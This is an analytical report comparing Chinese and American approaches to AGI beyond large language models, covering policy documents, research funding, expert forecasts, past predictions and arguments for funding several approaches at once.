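The best evidence of what the Chinese government wants is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the cautious word "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced scaling is the only route, or doesn't want to tie its strategy to a disputed concept.

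The same sentence encourages work on AI that handles several kinds of data, agents, embodied AI and swarms of cooperating agents. But the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the passage on AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

In Euclera's English translation, the plan also calls on scientists to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is the last in a list of goals for brain science, after new treatments for brain diseases. The plan also promises to increase the share of original and disruptive projects in national research programmes, and to find new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus" projects, meaning ideas that experts disagree about. That promise covers all of science, but it could help researchers whose approach to AI is out of fashion.

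In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that China's plan gives embodied AI the same high rank as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion. But this ranking is not a budget, and the plan doesn't set aside a specific sum for alternatives to LLMs.

The US government, like China's, has said that AI may move beyond today's methods. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that future breakthroughs could change AI as much as LLMs did, and recommends funding research into new paradigms. It is vaguer than the Chinese plan and doesn't mention a brain-inspired route to general intelligence.

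### What are China's LLM companies building?

China's best-known AI start-ups mostly work on language models, as their American rivals do. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, have both said that they aim to reach AGI by scaling LLMs, according to American Affairs. In Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, also for ChinaTalk, the four leading start-ups look like this:

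| Company | Main work | Beyond language |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language, mathematics and coding | Images and other data, but no clear interest in robots |
| Z.ai | Coding agents | Early investment in AI for the physical world |
| MiniMax | Models for several kinds of data, and coding agents | Images, sound and video |
| Moonshot | Coding agents | Not described |

In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was already writing 80% of its new code. That is the route to AGI that Amodei described at Davos, in which models help build their successors, although MiniMax didn't present it that way.

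These companies have also found ways to get more out of fewer chips. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution listed several in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less computation and memory, which Z.ai adopted. Moonshot built a model that can read a million tokens at a much lower cost. Chinese labs also rely heavily on "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These methods make LLMs cheaper but are not a move away from them.

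Larger Chinese companies have spread their work more widely. ByteDance and Tencent have invested in world models. Alibaba and Ant Group have each released a model to serve as a robot's brain, and Ant Group calls its model a step towards AGI. But Google also builds LLMs, world models and robot models, so this variety doesn't distinguish China from the United States.

### Is there a Chinese theory of AGI?

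Qian thinks the real difference is in how people expect AGI to arrive. American labs, in her account, increasingly expect AI to write better AI in a software loop. Many Chinese scientists and executives expect what she calls an "embodied closed loop", which has three steps:

1. Developers build a "brain" that handles language and images and includes a world model.
2. They put it in a robot or another machine that acts in the physical world.
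3. The results of its actions become a training signal, the model improves, and the cycle starts again.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, described almost exactly this loop in an interview. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, justifies this approach by arguing that a fixed dataset contains only what people have already expressed, so an AI needs to learn from the world to go beyond that. Zhang Bo, who began embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world.

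The idea is coherent, and it fits the component reading because the loop starts with a model that can use language. But nobody has completed the loop. The robots companies train today mostly learn from recordings and then stop learning, so the third step still depends on solving continual learning. Zhang Peng's company, Z.ai, spends most of its effort on coding agents. He also gave the interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public, and Qian accepts that executives talk about AGI for both commercial and scientific reasons.

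Her comparison is also uneven. She includes professors, state laboratories and robot makers on the Chinese side, but mainly the leading AI labs on the American side. If she had included American professors and robot companies, she would have found many people who favor world models or robots. American Affairs goes further and describes a uniform American view that AGI will emerge from scaling LLMs. This overlooks LeCun, who developed his ideas at Meta and New York University, as well as Marcus, Chollet and Fei-Fei Li.

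### What does the United States fund besides LLMs?

The United States spends a lot on other approaches, though far less than American companies spend on data centres. Brain research is one of the few areas where Chinese and American spending can be compared directly. The National Institutes of Health spent about $2.6 billion on the BRAIN Initiative from 2021 to 2025, although its annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The journal *Science* reported that the China Brain Project had 5 billion yuan, about $746 million, for the five-year plan that ended in 2025.

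The United States spent about 3.5 times as much as China on its brain programme and 7.5 times as much on AI infrastructure. The smaller ratio for brain research fits the idea that China gives alternatives to large language models a larger share of its spending than the United States does. This evidence is weak because both programmes pay mostly for neuroscience and medicine, Chinese researchers cost less, and Chinese local governments often add their own money.

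American agencies have also funded brain-inspired AI directly. In 2016 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started a programme of about $100 million called MICrONS, which helped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The programme aimed to learn how the cortex computes and apply this to machine learning. The American military's research agency, DARPA, had earlier funded IBM's TrueNorth, one of the best-known neuromorphic chips.

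Public robotics programmes are smaller. The International Federation of Robotics put the American government's National Robotics Initiative at $14 million in 2021 and China's "Intelligent Robots" research programme at $43.5 million in 2022. These figures exclude much larger military and space budgets and most spending by Chinese cities. A new $138 billion Chinese venture capital fund also targets embodied AI, according to Chan, but it covers many other technologies and much of the money has yet to be invested.

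Private investors have also funded several American start-ups pursuing other designs. World Labs has raised about $1 billion for world models. The robot maker Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, and Physical Intelligence raised $600 million for robot models that November. Neuralink and Merge Labs together raised about $900 million for brain-computer interfaces. These investments total about $3.5 billion, less than half a percent of the $764 billion that the five largest companies plan to spend this year.

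That percentage depends heavily on what counts as an alternative. Counting driverless cars as embodied AI would bring the total to nearly $20 billion, because Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026. A stricter count would leave out Physical Intelligence, because its models grew out of language models. The $764 billion isn't all for LLMs, because the same data centres also run search engines, store files and train robots.

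Some of the largest investments in alternatives to LLMs are outside both countries. LeCun's AMI has its headquarters in Paris. David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion to build AI that learns by RL instead of from human data, according to Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026).

The United States is also at or near the front in most of the alternatives. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA. Chan calls the robot models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind the best of their kind, and says Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as leaders in autonomous driving. China's advantage is in making robots. The Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan expects American companies to struggle to match Chinese production.

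So CSET is probably wrong if it means that China follows paths the United States has neglected. But it may well be right that China gives those paths a larger share of its effort than the United States does, because American companies spend so much on infrastructure for LLMs.

### Why does China support several approaches?

Three common explanations for the variety of research in China are that its scientists doubt LLMs, its companies lack chips, and its government wants AI that is useful in industry. These explanations predict different patterns in who would work on what, and when.

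Some of the Chinese research is older than the chip shortage, as we would expect if scientific conviction helped motivate it. The United States introduced its main export controls on AI chips in October 2022. By then, Zhang Bo had worked on embodied AI for decades, Zhu Songchun had founded BIGAI, and most of the Chinese researchers in CSET's 2020 survey had said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI.

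Doubt that LLMs alone can reach general intelligence doesn't fully explain the difference, because many Chinese sceptics have other objections. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, calls doubt about LLMs the prevailing consensus in China, citing a survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But that survey appeared in March 2023, before China had released a chatbot of its own. Several of the people Fu quotes are worried about waste. Robin Li, whose company Baidu sells an LLM, thinks companies should stop building so many similar large models and build applications on a few good ones.

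The shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a good reason to prefer methods that need less computing power. Horinger has enough computing power for most alternatives to LLMs. If all its chips worked together at 40% of their peak speed, it could repeat the largest RoboJEPA training run in about 50 minutes. An LLM run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, would take Horinger about six months and Colossus 2 about 13 days. A Chinese team could therefore compete on equal terms in world models today, but not in the largest LLMs.

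Qian suggests that the chip shortage may influence what people believe as well as what they have the resources to do. China's lack of chips would be a serious handicap in a race to automate coding, but its manufacturing would be an advantage if AGI needs bodies and factories. Caixin's commentary openly presents BIGAI's value-driven design as China's way forward under American chip restrictions. It also praises a Shanghai incubator that supports start-ups of the "post-language-model era", though one of them makes RAGFlow, a tool that finds documents for LLMs to read.

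But the companies that suffer most from the shortage have stayed with LLMs. DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by making their models more efficient. They can also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training computation would give it a 13-month lead without distillation, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts Chinese models about six months behind. A company can catch up this way only if it builds the same kind of model as the leader, so distillation gives Chinese companies a reason to stay with LLMs.

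This explanation would be easier to test if China had more chips. If its interest in robots and brain-inspired AI then faded, the shortage was probably a major cause. That test may be a long way off. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

The third explanation, a preference for industrial use, best accounts for where the state's money goes. A January 2026 plan calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in manufacturing by 2027, according to American Affairs. Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing an open-source model and 5 million yuan for a product useful in manufacturing or heavy industry. Qian thinks officials who support embodied AI mainly have China's shrinking workforce in mind. Robots that can pack boxes or care for old people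 would help with that problem even if they never lead to AGI.

Spiking networks and Tong Tong, the simulated child at BIGAI, depend on scientists who believe in them. Industrial policy doesn't explain these projects, since they have few buyers. It seems most likely that scientists' convictions led to much of the unusual research, that industrial policy pays for the robotics boom, and that the chip shortage makes both look more attractive. The boom could therefore continue even if every Chinese scientist came to believe in LLMs.

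### Does Beijing want AGI at all?

Hannas and Chang think China is serious about AGI, and Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Its evidence includes the national AI plan of 2017, the founding of BIGAI in 2020, and the "AI+" plan of August 2025. Jamestown considers spreading AI through the economy and developing AGI to be two parts of the same strategy.

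Much of this evidence could be about AI more broadly rather than AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian thinks that was a safe interpretation in 2017. Jamestown also counts speeches and meetings that were about AI or "general large models" rather than AGI. It treats a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping as part of the strategy, though it admits he didn't use the term for AGI in it.

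Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued the opposite in The Wire China in 2025. They found no sign of a huge state project to build AGI. In their view, most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough, and China's leaders cared more about economic development. Chan told Congress much the same in April 2026.

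Both sides cite the Politburo study session on AI that Xi led in April 2025. Jamestown treats his call to seize the opportunity and win the advantage as tacit support for AGI. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, cites the instruction to keep AI "application-oriented" and concludes that China wants adoption instead. The official account contains both phrases, so the session can't settle the dispute.

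Lu (2026), a Chinese scholar, offers a third view in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasting an American path centred on models with a Chinese path that treats AI as infrastructure, like a power grid. Lu argues that the American path may produce breakthroughs sooner but leaves less room to adjust if the main technique hits a limit. The Chinese path spreads the risk, but is harder to coordinate and makes breakthroughs harder to predict. Lu also writes that Chinese strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the Five-Year Plan, which came out three months before the article. The latest Chinese document Lu mentions is from January.

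The plan weakens the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing to build it. A government can pay scientists to explore AGI while putting most of its money and attention into factories, and the plan's wording fits that description well. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were arguing against a race, so they could accept the new sentence without changing their main conclusion.

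The government's aims are also a poor guide to what Chinese labs build. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, announced a system that fed records of its agents' work back into training. The institute said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that an American lab would call this self-improving AI, but that the institute presented it as support for the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

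## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Most forecasts of AGI give a date without saying what kind of system will achieve it, but a forecaster's view of LLMs still affects the date. Forecasters who think LLMs are enough need to allow only for the time developers will take to improve them, while sceptics have to allow time for someone to invent and build something else.

### How does a view about LLMs become a date?

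Let s be the chance that LLMs are enough on the extended reading, which allows RL, tools and memory. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 if they are enough, and b the chance that it arrives by 2035 if they aren't. Then:

chance of AGI by 2035 = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here are two people with invented but plausible numbers:

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are enough (s) | 80% | 20% |
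| AGI by 2035 if they are (a) | 70% | 50% |
| AGI by 2035 if they aren't (b) | 30% | 15% |
| **AGI by 2035** | **62%** | **22%** |

If the sceptic adopted only the enthusiast's value for s, the sceptic's forecast would rise from 22% to 43%. Adopting only the enthusiast's b would raise it to 34%, and only the enthusiast's a to 26%. The view of LLMs (s) affects the forecast most, mainly because the two people disagree about it most.

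Raising b by ten points would add 8 points to the sceptic's forecast, while raising s by ten points would add only 3.5. A sceptic who wants a more accurate forecast may therefore learn more from studying how fast researchers could build an alternative than from studying LLMs.

The formula also explains why some forecasters take little interest in the dispute. If LLMs could quickly find whatever design is missing, b would be nearly as large as a, and s would make little difference to the date.

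Some forecasters instead multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* puts the chance that AI will do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043 at 0.4%. It gives a 60% chance that researchers develop the necessary algorithms in time, then multiplies this by the chances of ten other steps. A long chain produces a small number even when each step looks likely. For example, eleven steps at 80% each give only 9%. One reader asked what the 60% covered, because a later step also allowed for algorithms that turn out not to work in a realistic time. If the steps overlap, the calculation counts the same failure twice. It also treats every step as necessary, whereas the formula above adds up different routes to the same result.

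### What did the AAAI survey ask?

The most quoted evidence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025 it published a report by 24 researchers on 17 topics, along with a survey of the wider field (AAAI, 2025). About 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were from North America.

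Some respondents may have skipped the question about AGI, because they could choose which topics to comment on. For example, only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. (Three-quarters of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.) If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the result would be 76% of about 150 people. That would still be a clear majority of those who answered, but people with strong views may have been more likely to choose the topic.

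Journalists also narrowed the question to language models. The Decoder's headline is about them, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that researchers doubted "the scaling up of large language models". The question's phrase "current AI approaches" could also include the reinforcement learning that AlphaGo used. But "scaling up" means only doing more of the same, so the question comes closest to testing the scaling-only reading. Yann LeCun also limited his claim to scaling when he said that we won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025).

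Developers have since gone beyond scaling and put far more effort into RL and agents, and the resulting systems have proved famous theorems and completed two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. These results don't show that the 76% were wrong about scaling alone. But their answers are a poor guide to what researchers now think of the extended reading, because OpenAI's first reasoning model was only six months old when the survey came out. The survey also didn't collect probabilities, so "unlikely" could mean 30% to one person and 3% to another, which are very different values of s in the formula.

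### Can researchers doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon?

Many seem to. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the median years by which they expected a 50% chance, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026):

| Year of survey | Median date |
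|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024, a few months before AAAI published its own. The respondents were different people from much the same field, so it is reasonable to combine their answers. Suppose a typical researcher gave current approaches a 25% chance of being enough and AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2042 whenever current approaches were enough, those cases would account for only 25 of the 50 percentage points. The other 25 would have to come from the 75% of cases where something new is needed, so the researcher would have to give AGI at least a 33% chance of arriving by 2042 in those cases. Such a researcher would doubt that current approaches are enough but still see a substantial chance of someone finding the missing ideas fairly soon.

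The exact dates are not very reliable, and the steady movement towards earlier dates is better evidence than any single date. AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer to a very similar question. Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when they were nearly two years old.

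### How do forecasting reviews treat a change of paradigm?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in April, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They list three disputes that divide forecasters: the one over scaling and new architectures, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast its abilities will grow. They find that definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people in the same organisation who look at the same data can still reach very different conclusions.

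They don't estimate how likely it is that a new paradigm is needed, but they advise governments to plan for several futures and decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Their examples of such evidence are an AI that completes several-week software projects by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. METR's 27-hour time horizon is about three and a half working days. At its current rate of doubling, it would reach two working weeks around May 2027.

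This advice makes sense for a government, but it leaves a gap in the forecasts. Many influential models extrapolate from computing power. Such a model can estimate when developers will have a certain amount of computing power, but not when somebody will have an idea that makes better use of it. (LLMs wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and people directed, checked and revised it.)

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind mostly expect the change of paradigm to come after AGI. Their June 2026 report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of agents, and AI that improves itself. These can happen together, so a new paradigm would add to progress but isn't required for it. They think the likely design of a human-level AGI is clearer than ever, though not certain. They also allow that the current paradigm may reach its limits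 by the end of the decade, before anyone has built an AGI.

They observe that training has become more efficient mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This makes s harder to define, because if AGI arrives after ten years of such changes, people may disagree on whether the result is still an LLM.

### Why do two forecasts from 2026 differ by decades?

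The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", now expects AGI-like systems very soon. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its panel gave much later dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set out the first forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the second:

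| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When they made the forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| What the AI must do | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | Beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Other conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and recognised as AGI by most of the panel |
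| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | 80% before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it happens |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters' median on the same assumption was 2047, slightly earlier than the panel's.

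The definitions don't explain the gap between the forecasts, because the AI Futures Project expects a more capable system than the panel does, and expects it sooner. The panel's requirements on price and availability could add some delay, but are unlikely to add decades, because computing costs have been falling so quickly.

Timing explains more, because the panel answered before AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR's report on Anthropic. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts expected eight hours by 2030. Reaching eight hours from that model's horizon takes less than one and a half doublings, or about five months at the rate METR reported in November. The panel would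 probably give earlier dates for AGI if asked again today.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a small change in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also wrote that their earlier method had a serious weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer.

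In November the forecasters focused on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one if it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

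Lifland and Halstead's team also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

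The methods give similar results, but they aren't independent because all of them rely on evidence from Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The team also couldn't work out why its earlier model had been so wrong, which calls for caution about a version built within days of the new data.

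In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Even people who expected slow progress have shortened their timelines. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, quotes Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, as saying in October that "long timelines aren't what they used to be".

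Neither forecast is much evidence about whether LLMs are enough. The panel's definition covers systems of any design. The AI Futures Project's forecast relies on LLMs to do the research, but the system that beats every expert could be a new design that those LLMs invented. In the formula, the project has mainly raised a and b for early dates, and its forecast is compatible with almost any value of s.

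### How have past predictions fared?

The eight predictions below, four from sceptics or cautious forecasters and four from enthusiasts, are a small test of both camps. Each is about what LLMs or systems built on them would or wouldn't do, and can be judged on the evidence of late 2026. The list leaves out the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists, because it wasn't about LLMs. It also leaves out Dario Amodei's remark that AGI "could come as early as 2026", because a claim that something could happen is almost impossible to disprove.

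| Date | Who | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | LeCun | Even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that objects on a table move with it | Wrong within about a year |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | About a 2% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
| January 2024 | LeCun | Only a major redesign can stop errors from ruining LLMs' long answers | Wrong: LLMs finish some tasks that take people over a day |
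| January 2025 | Gary Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Right, on most definitions |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Mostly too early, though coding agents spread |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed the deadline |
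| March 2025 | Benjamin Todd | Figures for what current trends would bring by the end of 2026 | Too low by October 2026 |

Marcus is the only one of the eight with a clear success, and his prediction was fairly safe. LeCun's mistakes are more serious than a wrong date because his reason why LLMs could never do these things turned out to be wrong. The enthusiasts mostly got the date wrong. Within a year of Amodei's prediction, MiniMax reported that AI wrote 80% of its new code.

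This sample isn't random, because people remember bold predictions, especially those that failed. The same problem affects AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which deliberately collects the loudest claims. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Todd, a writer who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that experts had also been too slow, and that only the leaders of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The ledger records whether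 a claim came true on time, while Todd measures how far off it was, so both can be right. Todd's assessment partly covered his own work, but he marked his own numbers down.

More systematic forecasts suggest that predictions of AI progress have lately been too cautious more often than too bold. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). This happened about 14 months later. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given roughly a 5% chance of it happening that soon.

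Some enthusiasts have good records over longer periods. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. That praise isn't independent, because the blogger worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Superforecasters don't have a clear advantage over experts, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions about AI and other global risks and found them about equally accurate.

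### What does the record show about the final question?

LeCun's failed predictions are good evidence that his argument about accumulating errors doesn't work, and they should make people slower to accept the next claim that LLMs will never do something. But LLMs could do everything the sceptics have so far called impossible and still lack something general intelligence needs.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how much a success should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gave LLMs a 30% chance of being enough. They thought AI had an 80% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 if LLMs are enough, and a 40% chance if they aren't. After the proof, their new value for s should be:

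(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

Someone who thinks mathematics has little to do with what LLMs lack might use 80% and 70% instead, and would end up at only 33%. Reasonable people can therefore see the same proof and reach different conclusions, because they disagree on whether mathematical ability is a sign of general ability. Evidence on continual learning, or on work that is hard to check, would change more minds, because critics expect LLMs to fail there.

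Missed deadlines have even less effect on s. If Amodei's prediction about code was a year too early, that is a reason to lower the chance of AGI by a near date, not the chance that LLMs will reach AGI. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project will also have been wrong about the speed of progress. Sceptics could cite that as evidence that LLMs won't reach AGI only if LLMs had also stopped improving at the things they still do badly.

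## Is it worth funding several approaches at once?

Nobody knows whether LLMs will be enough to reach general intelligence, so funders have to decide how much to spend on alternatives they may never need. Hannas and colleagues think the West spends too little on them. They call its reliance on LLMs a "monoculture", a farming term for growing a single crop, which can let one disease destroy the harvest.

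They partly blame the profit motive, and credit John Chen of RAND with the idea that companies look for quick wins and may neglect better strategies that take longer. They also think commercial interests have made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches, and quote François Chollet's complaint that LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

They recommend that the US government and other institutions support several approaches to general AI, and that the United States monitor Chinese research through open sources. CSET made a similar case in its report on embodied AI, adding that discoveries in one approach can help the others.

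Monitoring is the easier recommendation to defend, because a team of analysts costs very little compared with a data centre. With monitoring, American labs could copy a successful Chinese alternative sooner, and analysts could check China's claims before anyone spent money responding to them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that even China's spending on alternatives is hard to determine. Better information would also help with diplomacy. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CSET has an interest in this recommendation, though, since it described its 2023 study as a "one-shot" effort in search of a long-term sponsor.

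### A portfolio of four approaches

Suppose a funder has $10 billion. LLMs have at most a 50% chance of leading to AGI, and three alternatives have at most a 10% chance each. For each approach:

chance of success = maximum chance × spending / (spending + 1)

Spending is in billions of dollars. The first billion spent on LLMs buys a 25% chance of success, but the tenth adds only about half a point. These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. The table gives the chance that at least one approach succeeds:

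| How the funder divides $10 billion | Approaches fail independently | 30% chance that one obstacle stops them all | No diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on LLMs | 45.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 on LLMs, 1 on each alternative | 51.8% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| 2.5 on each approach | 48.5% | 45.2% | 18.9% |

If the approaches fail independently, moving $3 billion to the alternatives lowers the chance that LLMs succeed by less than two percentage points, while the alternatives add eight. An equal split is worse because it takes too much money from the most promising approach.

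In the middle column, each approach has the same chance as before, but there is a 30% chance that all four fail for the same reason. For example, LLMs, world models and robots might all need a method of continual learning that nobody can find. The benefit of moving $3 billion then falls from 6.3 points to 3.5, and an equal split does slightly worse than spending everything on LLMs.

In the last column, each billion up to $10 billion helps as much as the one before, so the funder should put everything into LLMs. The argument for spreading money therefore depends heavily on diminishing returns. LLMs do show diminishing returns when we measure the loss, but a small fall in the loss can sometimes produce a large gain in ability.

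### Could funders wait and switch later?

A funder could also spend $5 billion on LLMs first, find out whether they are enough, and divide the other $5 billion among the alternatives if they aren't. If the approaches fail independently, this gives a 51.9% chance of success, about the same as the best split in the table. But if the funder loses half the remaining money to hiring, retraining and rebuilding laboratories, the chance falls to 49.3%.

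Switching also takes time, and it requires a clear sign that LLMs have failed. There may never be one, because LLMs could keep improving for years without reaching AGI.

Some approaches are much easier to expand quickly than others. World models such as RoboJEPA run on the same kinds of chips as LLMs, so a company could give them more computing power almost at once. Approaches that need special hardware take longer to expand. Hooker (2020) estimates in *The Hardware Lottery* that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and that hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years. It therefore makes sense to start early on the slowest work, such as developing unusual chips, recording robots at work and training specialists.

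### What happened to neglected approaches in the past?

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" to describe when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. She dates backpropagation, the standard method of training them, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. But most researchers didn't accept deep neural networks as promising until about three decades after the main components had been developed.

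Neural networks need a huge number of simple multiplications, which a computer can do at the same time. Ordinary processors of the period worked through instructions mostly one by one. GPUs, though designed for graphics, were much better suited to the job. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

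This supports CSET's warning, since most AI researchers spent decades on rule-based systems while a better approach had little support, but it doesn't show that much more money would have helped. Governments paid for unusual computers in the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Connection Machine, but Hooker says their designers had rule-based AI in mind. The maker of the Connection Machine went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. Neural networks mainly needed enough support to keep a few groups working until suitable hardware arrived. In 2004, for example, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, with Yann LeCun among its members.

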